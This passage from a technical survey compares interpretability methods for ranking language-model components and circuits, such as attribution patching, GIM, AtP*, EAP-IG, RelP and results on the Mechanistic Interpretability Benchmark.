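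| Model and task | Error, attribution patching | Error, GIM | Top five found, attribution patching | Top five found, GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 25.7% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2% | 71.4% | 46.2% | 24.4% |

GIM had the lower error for only one combination of model and task, GPT-2 on greater-than. It found fewer of the right heads in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered the top five and top ten heads for each of nine combinations. The exception was the top five for Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where GIM led by a margin that Zhang and Wang attribute to noise.

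A loss of this kind isn't surprising, because all three of GIM's changes can move an estimate away from the effect of patching one head. The softmax change is designed to estimate a joint effect. Holding LayerNorm's scaling constant leaves out a response that occurs when a researcher patches the head. And if a head changes only the values in a later attention layer, not the attention weights, halving the gradient halves an estimate that needed no correction. These errors depend on the path, so they can change the ranking of the heads as well as the size of the estimates.

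The paper's other results are mixed. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, GIM's error for attention heads was 2.6%, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching. These figures seem to be medians over all heads, so GIM may do better on a typical head and worse on the most important ones. When Zhang and Wang averaged scores over prompts before ranking, the GIM and attribution patching rankings for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion agreed equally well with the true ranking, to three decimals on all four measures. This is hard to reconcile with GIM finding only 29.1% of the top five heads on the same task, compared with 47.3% for attribution patching.

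It is also unclear how closely Zhang and Wang's version of GIM matches the original. They say they followed the public implementation and modified the softmax step to remove the gradient term responsible for self-repair, but they don't mention a temperature or the other two changes. If removing the term means ignoring what the other positions lose when one score rises, the gradient in the three-position example would be 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25, about three times GIM's 0.077, and would overstate single effects even more. The same comparison gives AtP* an error of 2.9%, but they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues proposed a layer-by-layer procedure.

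Zhang and Wang don't think their result refutes GIM. They point out that GIM's developers built it to find faithful circuits by scoring connections, and say that this is a different goal from scoring single components accurately. On one measure of circuit faithfulness, GIM does outperform the other methods that Edin and colleagues compared. But whether a method scores connections or components is probably not the main difference. A method can score a connection, like a head, by the effect of patching it alone, and GIM would be inaccurate by that standard too wherever positions compensate for one another.

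It matters more whether the score should describe one change or several at once. A researcher who plans to verify the top of the list by patching heads one at a time needs estimates of single effects, which the QK fix provides for queries and keys. One who will ablate everything outside a circuit changes many components together, so joint effects are more relevant. Edin and colleagues likewise say that the choice depends on the causal question. GIM always assumes that a change affects all the interacting scores. They call this assumption naive because an early component can reach later attention layers by very many paths and may affect only some of the matching positions. They leave estimating when the assumption holds to future work.

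## What it costs to find the most important components

GradDrop and the QK fix are meant to give researchers a better list of components to check. Each check takes one run of the model, so the practical value of the two changes depends on how many runs the better list saves. Kramár and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared attribution patching, with and without their two changes, against several methods that use no gradients.

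### Counting the runs

They measured how many forward passes a researcher needs to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. The researcher first computes the estimates, then patches components one at a time in order of estimated effect until all K have turned up:

cost(K) = passes for the estimates + worst estimated rank among the K components with the largest true effects

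An oracle that knew the right order would need only K passes.

In GPT-2 small, for example, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on the IOI task. Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who patches heads in the order of that ranking therefore has to patch at least 27 to find the top seven. This one false negative adds at least 20 runs, one for each less important head (a false positive) ranked above it.

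That takes little compute in a model with only 144 heads. But Pythia-12B has 20,480 neurons in each of its 36 layers, and the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" has seven tokens, so there are about 5.2 million neurons to rank, counting each one once per token. If the estimates put one important neuron in 100,000th place, finding the top K neurons takes at least 100,000 passes whenever that neuron is among them, however well the estimates rank the others.

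To compare methods across models, Kramár and colleagues also reduce each cost curve to a single number relative to the oracle:

log(relative cost) = sum over K of (1/K) × log(cost(K)/K), divided by the sum over K of 1/K

The weight 1/K gives components ranked 10 to 100 about as much influence as those ranked 100 to 1,000. Without it, the largest values of K would dominate the average.

Methods that need a lot of computation before the first check score worse on this summary. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. AtP*, which adds GradDrop and the QK fix, takes about 40 on a 36-layer model. If both methods ranked the top 1,000 components perfectly, their relative costs would be 1.6 and 4.1, although they would differ by only 36 passes. Kramár and colleagues warn that this initial computation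 makes AtP* look worse on the summary, and refer readers to the full curves.

### Methods that use no gradients

The simplest alternative is to patch every component in random order. On an IOI sentence of 15 tokens, Pythia-12B has 86,400 attention components, counting each head's query, key, value and output at each position. Finding the most important one takes 43,200 runs on average, and finding the top ten takes about 78,500.

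When there are many prompt pairs, the researcher can do better by alternating between two steps. In the first, they patch each remaining component on one new prompt pair. In the second, they rank the components by their average effect so far and measure the top ones on all the pairs. This finds a component early if it has a large effect on many of the pairs.

The other rivals patch many components in a single run. Subsampling works as follows:

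1. Include each component in a subset at random, with probability p, and patch the whole subset at once.
2. Record the change in the output and repeat with a new subset.
3. For each component, take the average change over the subsets that contain it and subtract the average over those that don't.
4. Verify components in order of the size of this difference.

Every run contributes to the estimate for every component. With p = 0.03, each subset contains about 2,600 of the 86,400 attention components, and in 10,000 runs each component appears in about 300 subsets. The estimates are noisy because each result also includes the effects of the other components in the subset. If the results have a standard deviation of 0.30, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.018, and effects much smaller than that are undetectable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

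The Blocks method randomly assigns the components to groups of a fixed size and patches each group once. The researcher then patches the members of each group one by one, starting with the group that had the largest effect. With groups of 60, the first stage takes 1,440 runs for the 86,400 components. If the ten most important components are in ten different groups and those groups rank highest, patching their members takes another 600 runs. Larger groups reduce the number of runs in the first stage but increase it in the second.

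The Hierarchical method avoids this trade-off by patching a large group, splitting it into three if its effect is large compared with those of other groups, and repeating this down to single components. If only one of the 86,400 components had any effect, this would find it in roughly 31 runs. Real models are harder to search because a large group also contains many small effects that add up.

Grouping fails when two effects in the same group cancel. If patching one component lowers the output by 0.5 and patching another raises it by 0.5, the group appears to have no effect, and the researcher examines its components late or never. The Hierarchical method has this problem at every level, because it never gives a group a higher priority than the larger group it came from. Subsampling avoids the problem because the two components are usually in different subsets.

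### When effects do not add up

All three methods assume that patching a set of components changes the output by roughly the sum of their separate effects. To see what happens when this is false, Kramár and colleagues add an interaction term σ for each pair:

effect of a set = sum of separate effects + sum of σ over all pairs in the set

Whenever a subset contains component n, it contains each of the other components with probability p. On average, Subsampling therefore gives

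estimate for n = separate effect of n + p × (sum of σ between n and every other component)

A smaller p reduces the bias but also puts each component in fewer subsets. They tried 0.01 and 0.03 after larger values did worse in early tests.

Self-repair produces large interactions. If we treat the three name movers in the IOI circuit as one primary component and the eight backups as one backup component, Gong and colleagues' figures give separate effects of −0.28 and −0.30 and a joint effect of −1.30, so the interaction σ is −0.72. With p = 0.03, Subsampling would give the primary component −0.28 − 0.02 = −0.30, which is close to its separate effect and far from the joint effect. The two components would be in the same subset only about nine times in 10,000 runs.

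Patching components in groups of 60 would do no better. Two given components out of 86,400 would fall in the same group less than once in a thousand attempts. If they did, the group would score 1.30, but the researcher would then patch its members separately and record 0.28 and 0.30 for those two.

Self-repair therefore breaks the additivity assumption but has little effect on these rankings, at least as Kramár and colleagues judge them, because their ground truth is also the effect of patching one component alone. None of the methods they compare, including AtP*, would show that the pair matters more than its members.

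Interactions in the other direction can distort Subsampling's estimates more. Suppose 30 components work in sequence, and patching any one of them lowers the output by 1.00, after which patching a second changes nothing. Patching a component then makes a difference only in subsets that contain none of the other 29. At p = 0.03, 41% of subsets meet this condition, so the component's estimate shrinks from −1.00 to −0.41. The formula above would give −0.13, because it ignores interactions among three or more components.

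### What the comparison found

Kramár and colleagues used three single prompt pairs and two larger sets. One of the pairs, the random pair, comes from The Pile. Its clean prompt describes a worry that a festival might suffer, and its contrasting prompt is an unrelated passage about rules and regulations. One of the larger sets uses IOI sentences with six names, and in the other the model predicts "a" or "an" before an object, after two worked examples.

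| Prompts | Pairs | Components | Result | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona and Beijing | 1 | Neurons | Gradient methods cheapest, GradDrop finds further misses | AtP* |
| IOI sentence | 1 | Attention | Gradient methods cheapest, AtP* finds further misses | AtP* |
| Random text | 1 | Both | Gradient methods only somewhat less effective | AtP* |
| IOI with six names | 120 | Attention | QK fix helps, GradDrop adds little | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
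| "a" or "an" | 100 | Neurons | GradDrop adds little | Attribution patching |

Attribution patching beat all the methods that use no gradients, and AtP* improved on it. The gradient-free methods in turn beat patching in random order. The researchers set the gradient-free methods' options, such as group size, to whichever values needed the least compute, while the gradient methods have no settings to tune. This should have favoured the gradient-free methods, which makes the result more convincing.

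The linear estimate did only somewhat worse on the random pair, even though the two prompts have almost nothing in common and patching between them disturbs much more than one narrow computation. The method therefore doesn't seem to require a carefully matched contrasting prompt.

The number of passes needed depends heavily on whether the researcher has to find every important component. On the Barcelona and IOI pairs, Kramár and colleagues also counted the passes needed to find 90% of the top K, so that a list of the top 100 could lack ten. They conclude that only a small minority of components account for the misses that increase the number of passes AtP* needs. Someone who wants most of a circuit can therefore stop early. This is riskier for someone who needs to show that nothing important is missing, because the missing tenth consists of the components with the most misleading gradients.

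### Putting a limit on what was missed

Verifying the top 1,024 components doesn't show whether any lower-ranked component has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues use Subsampling to bound how large such an effect could be. They set aside the components that AtP* ranks highest, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the results for subsets that include each component with the results for subsets that don't.

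The comparison uses Welch's t-test, which tests a difference between two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. Normally the null hypothesis is that there is no effect. Here it is that the component has an effect of at least θ, since a large effect is what the researcher wants to rule out:

t = (θ − |average with the component − average without it|) / standard error of the difference

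A large t means that the observed difference is too small to be plausible if the true effect were θ. In the earlier example, the averages differ by 0.02 and the standard error is 0.018, so the smallest θ that the test rejects at 99% confidence is 0.02 + 2.34 × 0.018 ≈ 0.06.

The limit for all the remaining components is the smallest θ at which even the largest p-value among them is low enough. This needs no correction for the number of tests, because the conclusion holds only if every component passes. But the limit does depend on the noisiest estimate. Among 85,000 components with no effect, chance alone would make the largest measured difference about 4.4 standard errors, or 0.08. The limit would then be about 0.12, twice the figure for the single component above.

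In one example, the search had missed a component with a large effect, and the upper limit on the size of missed effects fell to that effect's true size fairly early. The other example had no large miss, and the limit kept falling as more runs were added.

The diagnostic is much more efficient with many prompt pairs. On a single pair, it uses 10,000 subset runs, about ten times as many as verifying 1,024 components takes. Verifying that many components on each of the 120 IOI pairs takes 122,880 runs, while Subsampling can draw a different pair for each run and average over all of them.

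The guarantee assumes that effects are roughly additive and that the results of the subset runs are close to normally distributed, without much skew. Kramár and colleagues say that this tended to hold in the data they inspected, and that a bootstrap test, which resamples the data instead of assuming a distribution, might be more reliable but would take more compute. Components that work in sequence could make the limit too low, though setting aside the top 1,024 probably removes the strongest members of any such chain.

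Two kinds of component can also matter even though they stay below the limit. A backup has little effect until something else fails, so the test can correctly rule out a large effect from the backup alone. With many prompt pairs, Subsampling averages signed effects, so a component that raises the output by 0.5 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half has an average effect of zero. The attribution patching score would detect that component because it averages magnitudes.

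### When to use which method

The recommendations in the table apply to small components, such as neurons and the parts of attention heads. Kramár and colleagues are less sure that a gradient estimate is accurate enough for whole layers, or for several layers at once. For these they suggest ordinary activation patching, which usually takes a manageable amount of compute because there are few layers. If a long prompt makes even that take too much compute, they suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and Subsampling for many pairs.

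How much checking to do depends on which errors matter. A researcher worried about missing an important component should verify the top-ranked components and then run the diagnostic. A researcher who can tolerate misses can leave out the diagnostic, and one who can also tolerate false positives can sometimes skip verification.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- They used few prompts, because finding the true effects means patching every component.
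- They tested how well the methods rank components, but not how accurate the estimated sizes are or how many false positives there are.
- They did not check whether the methods find the same components as researchers who had studied a circuit by hand.
- When they inserted clean values into the contrasting IOI prompts instead of the reverse, AtP* did notably worse, and they have no satisfactory explanation.
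- A single neuron may not be a meaningful unit. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features, may give better ones. Few features are active at once, so a researcher could have 20 to 50 times fewer components to patch than with neurons.

### Evidence from newer models

The comparison is from March 2024 and covers only Pythia. Later studies have tested parts of it on newer models, but with different measures of success.

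The closest study is from October 2026. Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in selected layers of larger models while developing a method that uses a few exact measurements to correct estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, the total error of plain attribution patching was only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total true effect. Its ranking led to nearly all of the ten largest effects, and GradDrop added little. These results support using plain attribution patching for neurons on single prompts too, although Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for that case.

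Getting every estimate right is much more expensive than finding the top ten. Zhang and colleagues counted how many neurons in a layer they had to verify, in order of estimated effect, before the total error fell to a given level:

| Model and task | Checks for 1% error | Checks for 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, IOI | 2,416 (17% of the layer) | 8,128 (57%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 5,664 (40%) | 9,904 (69%) |
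| Gemma-2-9B, subject–verb agreement | 32 (0.2%) | 5,472 (38%) |
| Qwen3-32B, IOI | 6,016 (24%) | 15,552 (61%) |
| Qwen3-32B, factual completion | 6,736 (26%) | 15,920 (62%) |
| Qwen3-32B, subject–verb agreement | 16 (0.1%) | 6,672 (26%) |

Much of the remaining error is therefore spread over neurons with small estimated effects, so checking neurons from the top of the list is slow to reach it. The Qwen figures are less certain because they come from 10 to 40 prompts per task.

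These researchers also measured time. Patching all 14,336 neurons in a Gemma layer took 53 to 125 seconds, while attribution patching took about 0.3 seconds, making it roughly 190 to 430 times faster. By this measure, attribution patching takes as long as 33 to 75 individual checks, whereas counting forward passes, as in the Pythia study, would put it at about four. Part of this gap may arise because the timings are for one layer at a time, while a single backward pass can serve every layer.

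The results are less encouraging for whole attention heads. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM with attribution patching, attribution patching's average error for the five most important heads was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects on IOI, but 42% to 69% on factual completion. This difference may not be due only to the task, because the factual prompts had one token replaced with a random word, a less natural change than swapping names. Zhang and Wang left out AtP* because it works on finer components, so the study doesn't show how much the QK fix would help in these models.

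Kramár and colleagues didn't test larger components such as the whole residual stream, but they suggest that holding LayerNorm's scaling fixed in the backward pass would probably improve the estimates there. In their simplified calculation, this helps when the clean and contrasting streams have similar lengths but point in quite different directions, and usually hurts when the two streams are close together. Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching on the residual stream of their GPT-2 small without LayerNorm and found it no more accurate than in the original model, so LayerNorm can't be the only obstacle.

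*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested whole layers in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching ranked the effects almost exactly as activation patching did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. In π0.5, it increasingly underestimated effects in the later layers. For changes to the direction in the instruction, it predicted the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the true effect was negative. Such an error would be a false positive in a ranking by size, and one run of activation patching would expose it. The underestimates are more serious for a search because they could push important later layers down the list.

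## Integrated gradients, relevance rules and benchmark results for whole circuits

The methods compared so far mostly rank components. A circuit also includes the connections between components, called edges, and a head may matter only because two or three later components use its output. Several methods therefore score edges. Their developers usually evaluate them by testing the whole circuit formed by the top-scoring edges, rather than checking components one at a time.

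### Scoring edges

An edge from component i to a later component j carries i's contribution to the residual stream that j reads. To measure the edge's effect exactly, a researcher gives j the contrasting value of that contribution, while every other component still receives the clean value from i. This takes one forward pass per edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately, and large models have billions, according to Edin and colleagues.

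Syed and colleagues proposed edge attribution patching (EAP) in 2023 to avoid these runs. It scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass:

Î(i → j) = (a_i(x′) − a_i(x)) · ∂L/∂h_j

Here a_i is the output of component i and h_j is the input to component j. The only difference from attribution patching is that the gradient is taken at j's input instead of i's output. Since i's output is part of the input to every later component that reads the stream, the scores of all edges leaving i add up to i's attribution patching score. A component that contributes +1.00 through its edge to the logits and −0.99 through an edge to a later head has two large edge scores, even though its own score is 0.01.

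Edge scores separate opposing effects only when those effects leave the component along different edges. The gradient at h_j combines everything that happens after j, so if j feeds two heads that work against each other, their effects can still cancel within the score of the edge into j.

### Integrating the gradient for one component

EAP uses the slope at a single point, so saturation affects it as much as it affects attribution patching. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its input features. The method averages the slope along a path between two inputs.

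The same idea works for one component n. Let f(a) again be the output measure when n has the value a and everything after it recomputes. Moving n in a straight line from its clean to its contrasting value gives

∫₀¹ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∇f(n(x) + α(n(x′) − n(x))) dα = f(n(x′)) − f(n(x)) = I(n)

The integrand is the rate at which the output changes with α, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating it from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output, the same quantity that activation patching measures. In the comparison of three failures at the start, integration would give −0.50 instead of −0.05 for both the cancelling and the saturated component. For the self-repaired component it would still give −0.05, because that is the component's true total effect.

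One run of activation patching gives f(n(x′)) directly, whereas computing the integral takes several forward and backward passes for the same component.

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average of the slope at k points, and the error can be large when k is small. For example, moving the earlier GELU neuron's input from −4 to 2 raises its output by 1.95. With k = 5, the usual formula uses the slopes at 0.8, −0.4, −1.6, −2.8 and −4, and gives an increase of 1.29. Using the slope at the midpoint of each fifth of the path gives 1.96.

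### Moving every component at once

Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in 2024 in EAP-IG. It keeps EAP's formula but averages the gradient at h_j over k mixtures of the clean and contrasting runs, using the same mixtures for every edge. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions. EAP-IG-inputs mixes the embeddings of the two prompts and recomputes the later activations from the result, while EAP-IG-activations mixes the activations directly.

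This reduces the computation enough to make the method practical, but the scores are no longer exact. The average slope for one component is now measured while the other components are also changing. In the inputs version, the formula multiplies by the full difference between a component's two activation values, which assumes that the activation moves steadily from one to the other, and it may not. With enough points, only the scores of the edges leaving the embedding are certain to add up to the total change in output.

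Two toy models show how this affects individual scores. In both, A and B equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one.

| Output | Patching A alone | Patching A and B | Slope at the clean values, score for A | Slope averaged over the joint path, score for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × B (both needed) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A + B − A × B (either is enough) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

When the model needs both components, averaging halves a score that was already right. But when either component is enough, A gets half of the joint effect, even though patching A alone has no effect. So EAP-IG can detect some redundancy that activation patching misses, for much the same reason that GIM can. As with GradDrop, the usual verification step would then discard A.

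### An adaptive path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that many points on the straight path are of little use. For one edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They call these stretches saturated and say they make the scores unfaithful.

Their method, EAP-GP, chooses each point from the one before it. Let G(γ) be the model's output when the activation has the value γ, and let γ* be its contrasting value. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to its contrasting value:

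next γ = γ − g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of ‖G(γ) − G(γ*)‖²

The score is then the activation difference times the average gradient over these points. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report that on six datasets, mostly with GPT-2 small, this finds circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than circuits of the same size found by earlier gradient methods.

EAP-GP's higher faithfulness may be real, but avoiding saturation is not a convincing explanation for it. An integral should include the flat stretches of a path. If the slope is 1 over the middle 60% of the path and 0 elsewhere, the output changes by 0.6 times the distance, but an average that skips the flat parts gives 1.0 times the distance. Integration along a curved path is exact if each slope is multiplied by the step taken there, but EAP-GP multiplies the average slope by the straight-line difference. Each step also has length 1 however far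 away the contrasting value is, so k steps may not reach it.

### Relevance rules

Relevance patching (RelP; Jafari et al., 2025) changes the backward pass instead of adding points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes RelP as multiplying the activation difference by a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of attribution methods. The rules in that family pass the output's score back through the network and keep the total constant across layers. GIM's rule of halving the gradient at products comes from the same family.

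A typical rule for a curved function uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope. For a GELU neuron with an input of 2, the ratio is 0.977 and the slope is 1.085. If a patch lowers the input to 0, the output falls by 1.95. The ratio predicts this exactly, while the slope predicts 2.17. But for the neuron that starts at −4 and moves to 2, the ratio at the starting point is about 0.00003, so the rule misses the change, as the gradient does, although EAP-IG would detect it.

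Keeping the total constant doesn't prevent cancellation either. Contributions of +3.00 and −2.95 add up to 0.05 under any such rule. The rule changes only the coefficient on each path, which may bring the two contributions closer to their true sizes or further away.

The compute totals below count a backward pass as two forward passes. The total for EAP-GP assumes that the same runs cover every component's path, and it would be much higher if each component needed separate runs.

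| Method | Passes per prompt pair | Equivalent forward passes with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 4 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 2 + k forward, k backward | 17 |
| EAP-GP | 2 + k forward, 2k backward | 27 |

EAP-GP also has to take its steps in order, whereas the mixtures in EAP-IG are independent and can run in one batch.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

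Different papers had tested these methods on different tasks, so Mueller and colleagues released a common test in 2025, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). The four tasks in its circuit track are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a challenge set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark excludes a model from any task on which it answers fewer than 75% of the questions correctly, so eleven combinations remain.

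A method submits its edge scores, and the benchmark builds nine circuits from them, containing at most 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from the contrasting prompt. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus that of the contrasting prompt's answer, N the full model and ∅ the model with every edge set to its contrasting value. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

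Two scores summarize the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

Suppose m is 3 in the full model and −3 when every edge is set to its contrasting value. A circuit with m = 0 has a faithfulness of 0.5. One with m = 6 has a faithfulness of 1.5, because it favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The extra 0.5 improves its score on CPR and worsens its score on CMD. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on a task.

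### Results on the benchmark

In 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods. Their hybrid ensemble averages the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that starts from the EAP-IG scores and learns which edges to remove.

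Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how they select edges. They resampled the training prompts, dropped edges whose scores changed sign, reserved part of the circuit for the most positive edges, and chose the final set by integer programming. Brunello and colleagues' method, IPE, scores whole paths from input to output.

The table gives CPR for the main methods. The GIM column comes from Edin and colleagues, who used GIM's backward pass inside EAP, and the other columns come from Arad and colleagues.

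| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | Hybrid ensemble | Nikankin's selection | IPE | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.35 | 2.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 1.29 | 3.20 | – | 3.01 | – | 3.54 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 2.08 | – | 2.39 | – | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | – | 1.04 | – | 1.09 |
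| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 2.47 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.49 | 1.64 | – | 1.70 | – | 2.52 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | – | 1.22 | – | 1.65 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | – | 1.63 | – | 2.36 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | – | – | – | 1.39 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | – | – | – | 1.65 |

GIM has the highest CPR in ten of the eleven rows, with an average of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.93 for EAP. GIM takes about as many passes as EAP. Two methods outside the table, which score components instead of edges, beat GIM on Llama's multiple-choice questions. Attribution patching scores 1.69, and a version with integrated gradients scores 1.87.

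The results aren't strictly comparable, because Edin and colleagues used the public test set and the shared task used a private one with unfamiliar names and objects. Yet the EAP and EAP-IG scores in the two papers are identical to two decimals in all eleven rows, so at least one paper's scores for these methods probably come from the other paper's test set. The hybrid ensemble's score for GPT-2 differs, at 2.43 on the private set and 2.23 in Edin and colleagues' table. A difference of 0.2 between methods may therefore mean little, but GIM's lead on the multiple-choice and science questions is larger.

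The table has no column for RelP because its test on MIB used the other score, CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ran this test only on Llama-3.1 and averaged the results over three random seeds.

By CMD, the methods are much closer together. The averages in the last column cover all eleven combinations.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
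|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Nikankin's selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on average only because of the results on IOI in Qwen-2.5, without which EAP is slightly ahead. Edin and colleagues report that GIM and EAP-IG are also comparable by this measure. Some shared-task entries do worse than the strongest baselines, although Arad and colleagues describe them all as at least comparable. IPE has a CMD of 0.57 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, and Nikankin and colleagues' selection has a CMD of 0.45 on Llama's multiple-choice questions, where EAP has 0.09.

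Edin and colleagues point out that the two measures might disagree because researchers select edges by the absolute size of their scores for CMD but keep the sign for CPR. A method that gets the sizes roughly right but some signs wrong would do well on CMD and badly on CPR. Cancellation could cause sign errors, for example by turning a true effect of +0.10 into an estimate of −0.01.

More accurate estimates of single edges don't always produce better circuits. Exact edge patching, which runs the model once per edge, has scores for three of the combinations. Its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 is 2.30, almost twice EAP's, but on the two Qwen-2.5 tasks it scores 1.21 and 0.85, below both EAP-IG-inputs and GIM. A circuit test changes thousands of edges together, so methods that estimate joint effects have an advantage that patching edges one at a time would not reveal.

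Replacement values also affect the scores. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP with Li and Janson's optimal constants has a CMD of 0.30, ten times the CMD of EAP with contrasting values. This is weak evidence against optimal ablation, because the benchmark also inserts contrasting values when it tests a circuit, which favours scores calculated in the same way.

### Why a high score can go to a circuit without backups

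MIB leaves the circuit intact and sets everything outside it to contrasting values. If the circuit includes the name movers, they still copy the right name and the backup heads contribute little, so setting the backups to their contrasting values lowers faithfulness only slightly. Wang and colleagues had already found in GPT-2 that a circuit without backups and negative name movers matched the full model more closely than the complete circuit did. At a fixed circuit size, including edges to and from backups also leaves less room for edges that would raise the score.

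The scoring methods also underrate backups. EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP, RelP and GIM all multiply some version of the gradient by the difference between a component's clean and contrasting outputs. A completely dormant backup writes almost nothing on either prompt, so the difference is close to zero, and so is the score for every edge leaving the backup, whatever the gradient. The IOI backups are partly active in the intact model, so they get some score, but it understates their importance after the name movers fail.

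CPR is also biased toward circuits that leave out components opposing the right answer. The hybrid ensemble scores 2.43 on IOI, so its circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, move the output more than twice as far from the contrasting baseline as the full model does. These circuits probably leave out heads like the negative name movers, which are part of how the model does the task.

A test like Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which ablates the same part of the circuit and the full model, could expose both omissions, but neither CPR nor CMD includes one.

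### How stable the rankings are

Nikankin and colleagues resampled the prompts because an edge could have a positive EAP-IG score on some examples of a task and a negative score on others. Dropping such edges may make a circuit more reliable on average, but it would also remove edges that really do have opposite effects on different prompts.

In May 2026, Li and Subramani measured how much circuits vary between examples and between tasks. They used six tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components by EAP-IG or RelP score. They defined the task's circuit as the components in at least half of these sets. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

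| | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Overlap between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Overlap here is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. Two random circuits that each contained 10% of the components would overlap by about 0.05.

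The coarse circuits are consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Circuits of neurons were far more specific, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next.

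The disagreement between the methods is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single ranking. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56, more than twice as much as the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, so changing the method alters the circuit more than changing the task. On individual examples, the rank correlation between the two methods' component scores averaged only 0.36. These figures don't show which method is closer to the true effects, because the comparison doesn't include activation patching.

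Li and Subramani also compared removing each task's circuit with removing a random set of the same size and composition. For most tasks, removing the circuit reduced performance more. For Boolean logic it made little difference, although the same heads and MLP layers recurred across examples. This test can't show whether those components are irrelevant to the task or the rest of the model compensated for their removal.

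### A ranking without contrasting prompts

All the methods above depend on a contrasting prompt, so a poor choice of prompt can change the ranking. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid this with spectral circuit analysis (SCA), which uses paraphrases instead. It works in three steps:

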